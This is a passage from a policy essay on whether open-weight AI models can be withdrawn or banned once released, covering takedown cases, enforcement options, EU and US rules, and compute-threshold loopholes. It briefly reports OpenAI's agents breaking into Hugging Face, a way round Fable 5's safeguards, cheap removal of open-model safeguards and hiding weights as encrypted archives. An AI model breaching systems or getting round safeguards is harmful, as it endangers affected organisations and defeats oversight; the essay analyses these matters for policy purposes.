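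By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to the same two sites. A link to a list of mirrors also appeared in the project's Discord chat. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could remove the model from the internet. The article came out about a week after the release, so this was a forecast, though a plausible one. In June 2026, more than two years later, Hugging Face's profile page *WizardLM* listed no public models, although the team has a second account there.

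Microsoft withdrew the model to test it before people used it, but the mirrors let people use it anyway. Still, the missed test doesn't mean the model was unusually toxic, and the episode may have done no harm.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from written descriptions. The New York company Runway hosted it on Hugging Face. A copy of Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page from 25 August 2024 shows that the files had been there for almost two years.

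The model had stayed online after an earlier takedown request over a possible rights dispute between Runway and Stability AI, another company connected with the model. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Legal issue(s)*, the site's staff marked the repository as disputed and asked both companies to comment while they waited for a formal legal demand.

Runway itself deleted the model on Thursday 29 August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* confirms the removal and explains that in December 2023 a Stanford report had found links to child abuse images in LAION, a database that developers used to train image generators. The report named an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images. Its author, David Thiel, wanted developers to stop distributing such models. A few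 days before the removal, a researcher at Berkeley had asked Runway why this one was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. The timing suggests that the criticism played a part, but Runway did not say so.

Within about ten days, volunteers had put a mirror of the model on the same site. The mirror had 3.77 million monthly downloads in April 2025, according to its Hugging Face page, *SD v1.5*. In September 2025 the commercial service DeepInfra still offered the model under Runway's name on its *Stable-Diffusion-v1-5* page. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes another mirror, which was online in August 2026. For anyone who wanted to generate the images that worried Thiel, the withdrawal mainly changed where to find the model.

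### Mage-Flow, 2026

The most recent removal also involved Microsoft. On 22 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) released Mage-Flow, a set of 4-billion-parameter models for generating and editing images, on Hugging Face.

The models were up for about a week. One of the official pages, Microsoft's *Mage-Flow-Base*, was still live on 28 July. *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, an article on the small news site Daily News, reported error messages at the official addresses by the 29th. However, the owner of a mirror says they downloaded one of the models from Microsoft "on/around" 30 July. Microsoft may have removed the models at different times, or one of these dates may be off by a day. Microsoft does not seem to have explained the removal publicly.

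That mirror is an example of what remains after a withdrawal. M-vdBerg says in *Mage-Flow* that it contains the unaltered files, with checksums and Microsoft's original documentation. Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute it, but M-vdBerg offers to delete the mirror if a rights holder asks. There were also converted versions that didn't depend on the official page, such as Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow*, which included an 8-bit file for a popular image-generation program.

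If Microsoft accepted M-vdBerg's offer, it could remove one convenient source with a single message. The converted versions would need separate requests, and anyone who had kept the files could upload them again.

### What the removals achieved

Removing the official copy can break other people's software, because many programs fetch a model's weights from a named repository when they run. After Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, Dhruv Nair, who works on a widely used library for image models, warned that one of the library's loading functions had stopped working because it needed to read settings from Runway's repository. The function still worked for people whose computers had saved a copy, and everyone else could name a different repository.

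Maintained projects were easy to repair. In *Change model repo id* (hysts), the developer replaced Runway's name with the mirror's in one line of code. But somebody had to know about the problem and fix it, so programs that nobody maintained probably stayed broken. In July 2025, nearly a year after the deletion, a user called aki0327 thought a licensing error was blocking the download until another user pointed to the mirror.

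A company can withdraw a closed model completely by ending access to it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications that depended on models running on a company's servers. When developers replaced a retired model, four times out of five they did so only after it had stopped working. These late switches were more common when the company gave shorter notice. The developers had to adapt their software to a different model, whereas users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 could keep using it.

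Announcing in advance that open weights will be withdrawn gives honest users time to adjust, but it also gives archivists time to copy everything. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models made to imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short period before removing the models. Users organised on Discord to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them re-uploaded to Hugging Face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), which discusses the same ban, concludes that a platform cannot fully recall what it has already let people download.

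Withdrawal also ends official support. M-vdBerg promises no safety review, evaluation or help with the Mage-Flow mirror. A safety drawback of withdrawal is that if Microsoft later found a flaw in the model, it would have no official download page where it could warn people still using it or post a corrected version.

Some evidence suggests that fewer people find a model after it is withdrawn. Monthly downloads from the main Stable Diffusion 1.5 mirror fell 37 per cent in seven months, to 2.36 million by November 2025, according to Hugging Face. Downloads of a companion model for editing parts of an image fell much further, from 3.31 million to 476,000. But the decline may have had little to do with Runway's decision to withdraw the model, since the mirror was already well established by April and newer image generators were competing with it throughout.

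Making withdrawn weights even slightly harder to find could be worthwhile. A determined attacker will search for a torrent, but someone acting on impulse may give up after an error message. None of the four cases shows how many people gave up.

### How often deleted models survive

No published study seems to give the share of deleted models that remain available. The closest is *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a survey of image models advertised by their makers for purposes that the main sharing sites prohibit or restrict, such as explicit images. It includes 8,318 models listed on CivArchive, a site originally created to preserve models deleted elsewhere. Civitai had already removed 997 of these (12 per cent), but people could still get them through CivArchive.

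Those 997 models all survived deletion from Civitai. To calculate a survival rate, Wang and colleagues would also need the total number of models Civitai deleted, including those nobody saved. If the total was 1,000, almost all of them survived, but if it was 10,000, nine-tenths may have disappeared.

CivArchive mostly provides links to files, which are stored mainly on Hugging Face. For 2,099 of the models, Wang and colleagues traced the links to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, which came from only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could therefore disrupt much of the archive by acting against a few hundred accounts, but it would first have to find them. About 80 per cent of the repositories have no description or an empty one, which makes them harder for moderators to notice and leaves anyone who downloads the files without the maker's warnings.

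Retracted research datasets are a comparable case. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites a study of three large image collections that were already well known when their creators retracted them. The collections remained available on file-sharing sites and inside other datasets, and researchers used them hundreds of times in papers published months after the retractions.

The four model cases have the same bias. Journalists and users noticed these removals because many people wanted the models, and popular models are the most likely to have copies elsewhere. Most models get far less attention. *Bolo* (2026), which collected data on 2.25 million models from Hugging Face, found that a substantial fraction had between 10 and 1,000 downloads. If the owner deletes such a model, nobody would report it, and there may be no other copy, or the only one may belong to someone who has forgotten about it.

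A model's popularity could strongly affect whether it reappears after its owner deletes it. Suppose that one download in a thousand leaves a complete copy with someone who would upload it again, and that these people act independently. A model with 10 downloads then has a 1 per cent chance of reappearing. With 1,000 downloads the chance is 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is almost 100 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption, and a single archivist can save thousands of obscure models, as CivArchive's contributors do. Still, a developer that quickly withdraws a little-known model has a real chance of keeping it out of circulation.

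Meta has no such chance with the 405B. Suppose only one in a thousand of its 24.5 million listed downloads was a person fetching the whole model, and only one in a thousand of those people would upload it again. About 24 people would still be ready to replace whatever Meta deleted.

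## Banning the hosting and use of a released model

A government that wanted Llama 3 out of use would have to order everyone who supplies or runs it to stop, not only Meta. Suppose a country decides in December 2026 to forbid anyone from hosting, supplying or running any of Llama 3's three sizes. No government seems to have proposed this, but American officials spent part of 2026 considering something similar for Chinese models.

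A ban on hosting and using a released model would apply to a few large companies and a huge number of private individuals. How easily an inspector could catch any of them depends largely on the machine they need to run the model.

### The machines that can run Llama 3

To produce each token, a computer has to read every weight of a dense model from its memory. The weights therefore have to fit in memory, and the memory's speed limits how fast the model can answer a single user:

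tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the weights

| Model and bits per weight | Size | Example machine | Memory speed | Upper limit for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B at 4 bits | 4 GB | Ordinary recent laptop | 100 GB per second | 25 tokens per second |
| 70B at 4 bits | 35 GB | Apple laptop with 64 GB of memory | 400 GB per second | 11 tokens per second |
| 405B at 4 bits | 203 GB | Apple desktop with 512 GB of memory | 819 GB per second | 4 tokens per second |
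| 405B at 8 bits | 405 GB | Server with eight H100 chips | 26,800 GB per second | 66 tokens per second |

A laptop can run the 8B model without an internet connection and produce answers faster than its owner can read them (people read roughly five or six tokens a second). The 405B model at 8 bits needs an eight-chip server, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars and can draw about 10 kilowatts, so most such servers are in data centres.

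The Apple desktop, which Apple began selling in 2025 for roughly $10,000, is an exception. It can hold the 405B model if its owner accepts 4-bit weights and slow answers. That might suit a single user but not a business with many customers, because a data-centre server can process many requests in each pass through the weights and so produces far more text for the money.

Some newer open models are much harder to run at home. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up 1,400 gigabytes, and at least 18 H100s would be needed to hold them in memory.

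A ban on models above 10²⁵ FLOP would cover only one Llama 3 model, the one that is hardest to run in private. A ban starting at 10²³ FLOP would also cover the 8B model, which can run on a laptop, so the government would have to police laptops to enforce it.

### Meta and the hosting sites

A ban would be easiest to enforce against Meta. The government could order it to delete its repositories, remove the models from its own products and stop granting licences. Officials could check most of this with a web browser.

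The order would not end existing licences by itself. The Llama 3.1 licence has no expiry date, and Meta can terminate it only if a user breaks the terms. But those terms require users to obey applicable law, so once running the model was illegal, Meta could terminate the licences of people it identified as still running it and demand that they delete their files.

A ban could require hosting sites such as Hugging Face to remove Meta's pages for Llama 3.1 405B, take down mirrors and block new uploads. Officials could search the sites for the model's name, and the sites could automate some of the detection. Compression changes a file's hash, so hash matching would miss compressed copies, but an upload normally includes a small configuration file that lists the model's dimensions. A language model with 126 layers, each passing on 16,384 numbers per token, is almost certainly Llama 3.1 405B or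 something made from it.

Someone can evade this check by uploading the weights as an encrypted archive with a dull name. Few people would find the archive without a link, so the order would still make the model less convenient to get. Anyone who looked could also get it through torrents and foreign sites.

### Cloud providers

Some cloud companies offer Llama under its own name as a ready-made service. A ban could make them stop, and an official could detect a breach by opening an account. If a company sold the model under another name, the official could compare the model's answers with those of a known copy, though fine-tuning would make the comparison less reliable.

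Cloud companies also rent out bare servers, on which customers can load whatever they like. The provider knows who is paying and how many chips they have, but it doesn't normally look at the files, and the customer may have encrypted them. An order could require customers to declare which models they run, but this would identify only those who answer honestly. It could also require inspections, but these would considerably reduce every other customer's privacy.

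The American chip rule of November 2026 would do little to help enforce such a ban. Its threshold equals about 95 eight-chip H100 servers, but one of those servers is enough to run the 405B model. A regulator looking for inference would have to investigate thousands of ordinary customers who each rent very little computing power.

Even so, a company that sells access to a banned model has to tell buyers what it is selling. The use most likely to continue in data centres is therefore by customers who rent a server to run the model internally and don't tell anyone.

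### Businesses

A ban on business use could require a company to list the models in its products, replace Llama and certify that it had done so. A US order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how a government might write such a rule. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products and stop buying them, in an order dated 24 July 2026 but made public only on 19 October. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

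DHS encouraged agencies to monitor network traffic until they finished removing DeepSeek. Monitoring can catch an employee using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China. It is much less likely to catch downloaded weights on the agency's own server, because they can run without an outside connection. The two uses also carry different risks. Most of the DHS warnings reported in The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* concern data reaching China, but DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware.

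Investigators trying to find a renamed model inside a company mostly have to ask the company. In a report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) describe a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Anysphere had built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a customer could have used the Chinese model without seeing its name.

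Careful companies are easier to inspect. DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files against cryptographic hashes, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). A company that does this probably has records of which files it used, while one that lets engineers download whatever they want may not know which files it used.

Insiders can also report violations. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with developers of general-purpose models, and a separate one for companies that build on those models and suspect the developer of breaking the rules. If a Llama ban had a similar channel, insiders would probably report more large companies than small ones, because large companies have more employees who might report them.

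Most established businesses would probably comply without an inspection, because they have contracts, insurers and customers to think about, and newer models could replace Llama 3 for most purposes. That would leave use by small companies and copies inside old software that nobody had checked.

### Private users

The government could make it an offence to run Llama 3 at home or even to possess the file, but it would have almost no way to detect either. A person using the 8B version offline sends nothing over the network, and police would normally find the model only if they seized the computer for some other reason or the owner wrote about it online.

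To enforce a ban, a government could start by demanding records of who requested the model. Meta's official Llama pages on Hugging Face, for example, ask for a name, date of birth and country before allowing a download. But these records would not show who still had the model, and they would not identify anyone who used a mirror or a false name. Searching homes based on them would be far too harsh, since people obtained the model legally.

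Many governments have avoided the problem by banning use on equipment they control. An order described in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) covers state-issued devices, contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state wireless network. A state employee could still run the same model on a personal laptop at home.

### People abroad

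A country's ban doesn't bind a foreign company that hosts Llama 3 for its own customers. The country could order internet providers to block foreign sites that host the model, or stop its citizens from paying for the service. It could find these sites by searching the web, as easily as its citizens could. But blocked users could use a virtual private network, which hides the site they are visiting from their internet provider.

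If the United States imposed the ban, it could at least give orders to Meta and the largest American cloud companies, over which a small country would have little influence. In both cases, foreign developers could keep improving the model and publishing new versions, which anyone inside the country could also download.

### The EU's power over models

The EU already has a power that could support part of such a ban. Article 93 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026 according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its basic duties or to reduce a risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Here the provider is the developer, so for Llama 3 the request would go to Meta.

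The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making a request. If a developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation gives serious grounds for concern. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not include this condition, though any measure must be necessary and appropriate.

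The word "request" is milder than the power behind it. Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply.

The Act defines recall only for an AI system, meaning a finished product such as a chatbot, and not for the model inside it. Under Article 3, recalling a system means trying to have it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled once deployers have it. Withdrawal, also defined only for systems, means trying to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

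A court might apply the same definitions to models by analogy. Meta would then probably have to make a serious attempt at recall, for example by writing to known licensees and asking hosts to delete their copies, but it wouldn't be in breach merely because some copies survived. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so even a broad reading of recall might not cover a copy on a hobbyist's laptop.

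Article 93 applies only to providers, and a site that merely stores Meta's files is not a provider. To make Hugging Face delete a copy of those files, European authorities would probably need another law, such as the Digital Services Act, which requires hosts to deal with notices of illegal content. It is unclear whether a request to Meta under Article 93 would make someone else's copy illegal, or whether the Commission could use Article 93 on Llama 3 before Meta's grace period ends in August 2027.

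The Commission has been able to use Article 93 since 2 August 2026, but no use of it seems to have become public by early December. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, mentioned it on 11 September after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as warning that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was talking about companies that run their most advanced models mainly on their own servers, where a withdrawal would work.

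The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler was still treating them as the new development on 2 December, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some covered safety and security, including how developers monitor models already on the market. The Commission sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

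The AI Office has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counts 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team. It would be strange for teams this small to prioritize a long campaign against copies of a 2024 model.

### The American argument over Chinese models

The United States came closer to a real ban, but one based on a model's origin rather than its training compute. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's success alarmed American investors. The bill would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, starting 180 days after becoming law.

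The bill defined that technology as anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, which is broad enough to include model weights and much else. Wilful violations would have carried the criminal penalties in export-control law. 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* reported these as up to 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine, or both, for someone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model.

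The import clause would still not have covered copies of DeepSeek downloaded before the deadline, because it did not prohibit possession or use. It was also unclear whether copying a Chinese model from a server in Virginia counted as importing it. Even so, the threat of prison might have frightened many people into deleting their copies.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told 404 Media that the bill's penalties could be ruinous for researchers and ordinary users. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill could damage the American lead it was supposed to protect. A June 2026 copy of wtfvote.us's tracking page, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), shows no action on the bill since it was referred to a committee. The bill will lapse when this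 Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

The idea came up again in July 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by the 27th, which it did. The model was available for eleven days before the weights were, but Washington could not simply order Moonshot, a Chinese company, to keep them private.

Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested sanctions the same day.

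The proposals would have affected published weights in different ways. The Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, but it generally doesn't stop them from using what the company gives away. Americans can download Zhipu's models, for example, even though Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025. A cloud ban could have limited use more, since few businesses have the 18 or more H100s needed to run Kimi K3. But a cloud company can host free weights without doing business with their developer, so the ban would have needed to mention hosting explicitly.

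American companies disagreed about the plan largely in line with their interests. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, according to the Times. Nvidia, which sells chips to almost everyone, opposed the restrictions. In a letter of 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies argued that open weights strengthen competition. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies had sent their own letter two days earlier, citing a survey in which nearly half of the founders surveyed used open-weight models in their products.

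By August the administration had backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the administration had still not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. The DeepSeek order appeared four days later, and the rule on renting chips abroad followed in November. Neither stops a private American company from running a Chinese model it has downloaded.

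The House committees want to go further, but mostly where the government is already the owner, customer or regulator. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists proposals to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. The proposals do not include a general ban on private use, and the government had not adopted one by early December.

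### The suspension of Fable 5

The government had meanwhile shown how quickly it could shut off a closed model. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

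The government apparently feared that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It complied with the directive but objected to it. Two weeks later the government exempted some trusted partners, and Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, according to National Law Review. Mythos stayed restricted to approved American institutions.

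The same letter sent to Meta about Llama 3.1 405B would have stopped only Meta's own service and official downloads. Meta also couldn't have added safeguards to other people's copies, as Anthropic did with Fable before switching it back on.

The government's control over Fable harmed the model's users. American customers lost access because of an order about foreigners, and they had no copy of their own to run. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to look for software that called the models automatically, since it might stop working. Experiences like this give companies a reason to choose open-weight models, because no later order can switch them off.

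### The precedent of the gun files

American officials have tried before to use export law against files on the internet. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, published designs for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Within days the State Department ordered the group to take the files down while officials decided whether posting them was an unlicensed export of weapons data. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies were on file-sharing sites.

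Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing among other things that the order violated its freedom of speech. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the restrictions while the case continued, without deciding the speech question. It reasoned that if the group won a temporary right to publish and later lost the case, the new files would stay online essentially forever. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and a judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement.

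Litigation over the designs continued for years after the government's letter, while anyone could find the Liberator online. The appeals court's reasoning concerned files the group had not yet posted, so it supports blocking a release much more strongly than it supports removing copies already in circulation. A government trying to ban Llama 3 in 2026 would be acting more than two years after publication, rather than a few days.

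It is also unsettled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects computer source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The case for protecting weights is weaker, since people don't write them by hand and can't read them as an argument. Still, researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on their work, and an order against publishing them would probably face a First Amendment challenge for that reason. A ban on a cloud company selling access to Llama would look more like ordinary business regulation.

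Export rules normally don't cover published information, but in 2020 the Commerce Department made an exception for files for 3D-printed guns that are posted online and ready to load into a printer. It could try to write a similar exception for model weights, which might deter American developers from posting new models but would not retrieve those already posted.

### Who would obey

A ban that misses private copies may still end most commercial use, because the largest users are companies that can't easily hide and don't want to break the law. Even the possibility of restrictions may change what they do. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This evidence is ambiguous because Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, which has its own reasons to drop Kimi,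 a competitor to its Grok models.

The value of ending commercial use depends on the danger. The House committees worry that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers, as rural phone companies did on Huawei. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei's equipment. A ban on business use suits that problem, since hobbyists contribute little to it. It is also better to act early, before companies have built more products on the models.

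The committees also cite breaches at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. However, an attacker who is already breaking the law will not delete a model to comply with a ban. A ban might cut off access to a convenient cloud service, and losing that access matters more for a very large model than for one that runs on a laptop. But the attacker could still rent a server under a false name or use a stolen account.

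A ban would mostly burden lawful users. A company might have to retest its product with a new model, and a researcher might be unable to repeat an experiment done on Llama 3. In July, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published an essay opposing a ban on Chinese open models. The essay points out that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the attack because hosted models had blocked the work. A ban could have denied Hugging Face that tool. The example is a good one, though the essay's author isn't disinterested, since he works for a firm that invests in technology companies.

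The DeepSeek order offers a way to reduce such drawbacks. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies can request an exception if they describe the need and any other steps they will take to limit the risk, and that DHS must review the whole order every year. A ban on Llama 3 could let security researchers keep their copies on similar terms. The yearly review would be especially useful for a model that old, since there would be less reason to keep the ban each time a better model became free to download.

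## Fine-tuned copies and newer models that stay below the threshold

A government that bans Llama 3.1 405B has to decide which other files count as the same model, because people alter the weights and publish the results under new names. It also has to deal with later models that can do the same things without using Meta's weights. A compute threshold covers few of these altered or later models, because they usually take far less computation than the original training run.

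### Fine-tuning the 405B

Fine-tuning is ordinary training on extra data, so the 6ND formula still applies. Suppose a company fine-tunes the 405B on a billion tokens of its own documents:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about 0.006 per cent of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta used. At the speed Meta's chips achieved, 128 H100s would do this much computation in about 13 hours. Anyone can also cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

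A law that counts only the new compute will not cover this fine-tune, which used about 1/4,000 of the EU's threshold. But if the law adds Meta's compute to the company's, every altered copy of the 405B model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, including one a hobbyist made over a weekend. Legislators therefore need a separate rule for when someone who alters a model becomes responsible for it.

### The EU's one-third rule

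Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification makes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

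A third of the 405B's compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the billion-token fine-tune falls short by a factor of more than 5,000. If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | A third of its compute | Extra training tokens needed | Fallback if compute is unknown | Extra training tokens needed |
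|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 trillion | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 690 billion |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 trillion | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 79 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.2 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.4 trillion |

The third column hardly changes from one model to the next. Training a larger model on a given amount of text takes more compute, and the Commission made the threshold relative so that it would not discourage people from modifying small models. The fallback figures vary more between models and are much stricter, by a factor of 63 for the 70B, so a company that modifies a model whose developer hasn't disclosed its training compute has good reason to estimate it. Meta's published figures should make the fallback unnecessary for Llama 3.

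A modifier that passes the one-third mark has to document only its own changes and data, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties. One of the Commission's reasons is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect the risks. This implies that Meta's own risk assessment of the 405B should already account for smaller modifications.

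The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that the rule applies only to outsiders, since a developer's own further training never creates a new model.

Several outside companies working in turn could also change a model substantially without any of them becoming a provider. If four companies each added a quarter of the 405B's original training compute, together they would double the total. The guidelines don't specify whether a later company should compare its added compute with that of Meta's original or of the version it started from, but either way each company stays below the one-third threshold.

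California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 models would not have counted, because no Llama 3 model reached the 10²⁶ operations needed for the starting model to be covered. SB 53 adds the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning to the compute used to train the starting model.

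### More ability from the same training compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that could give a developer a more capable model without taking it over a compute threshold. The paper is about the AI Act and Executive Order 14110, but its proposals would work with any compute threshold.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed remedy |
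|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning | None, but the law may not count it | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Reusing a model, including distillation | Up to about tenfold | Cover any model whose teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Expanding a smaller model | 20 to 76% | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or cautiously to 2 × 10²⁴ |
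| Using more compute per answer | About a hundredfold, for 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference | Convert the excess into training compute and add it |

#### Fine-tuning

The 15 per cent figure is meant to be the smallest amount of extra training that makes a detectable difference. Pistillo and Villalobos put the random variation in a model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts unfamiliar text, at about 1 per cent. They therefore look for a 2 per cent improvement, to be confident that it isn't chance. In the scaling law they use, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so a 2 per cent improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times as much compute. They round the extra 14.4 per cent up to 15.

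For the 405B, 15 per cent of pre-training compute is 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train it on 2.3 trillion tokens. The billion-token fine-tune is still more than 2,000 times too small to reach the threshold, as Pistillo and Villalobos intend. They want to catch retraining disguised as fine-tuning without covering the makers of the more than 80,000 modified Llama models that Hugging Face listed at the end of 2024. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of a model's pre-training compute.

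Average loss is a poor guide to any particular ability. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three families of fine-tuned models, including Google's Minerva, which specialises in mathematics. All used less than 10 per cent of the original compute, and the results show that fine-tuning can matter a good deal for narrow tasks. They also cite a training method called UL2R that produced drastic improvements with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. Someone could therefore add a dangerous skill to a model with far less compute than either the 15 per cent or the one-third threshold.

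#### Distillation and other reuse

In the strict form of distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. Companies with closed models rarely reveal all of these probabilities, but anyone who has downloaded the 405B model can calculate them.

Estimates of how much compute this saves vary widely. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. In one comparison by Pistillo and Villalobos, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute than ordinary ones, a saving of only 2.5 times. They also discuss related methods for agents that learn by trial and error, including "reincarnation", in which a new agent starts from an earlier agent's work. The new agent can match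 the earlier one with 10 to 15 times less compute, but surpassing it takes only two to five times less. Pistillo and Villalobos's tenfold figure is a reasonable upper estimate, so a threshold based on it would often be too strict.

Suppose someone uses the 405B to teach an 8-billion-parameter model, with as much training as Meta gave the original 8B. Training the student would take 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁴, would not catch it, but a rule covering every student whose teacher is above the threshold would. That rule would also impose the duties of a frontier developer on small teams, if the regulator could find out which model theirs had learned from. Meta's licence lets anybody train on the 405B's outputs, and distillation doesn't take a large company. A team of six developed Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

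The Commission has since taken the opposite approach in its guidelines, which exclude the compute used to train a distillation teacher from the student's total. A company could therefore train a teacher above 10²⁵ FLOP, never sell it in Europe and market only the student. Harned, a lawyer, described this route in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* before California vetoed SB 1047, but noted that it might fail because the AI Act allows the Commission to judge a model by benchmarks as well as compute. It might also fail under the guidelines, which treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it supplies to others, and a teacher might fit that description.

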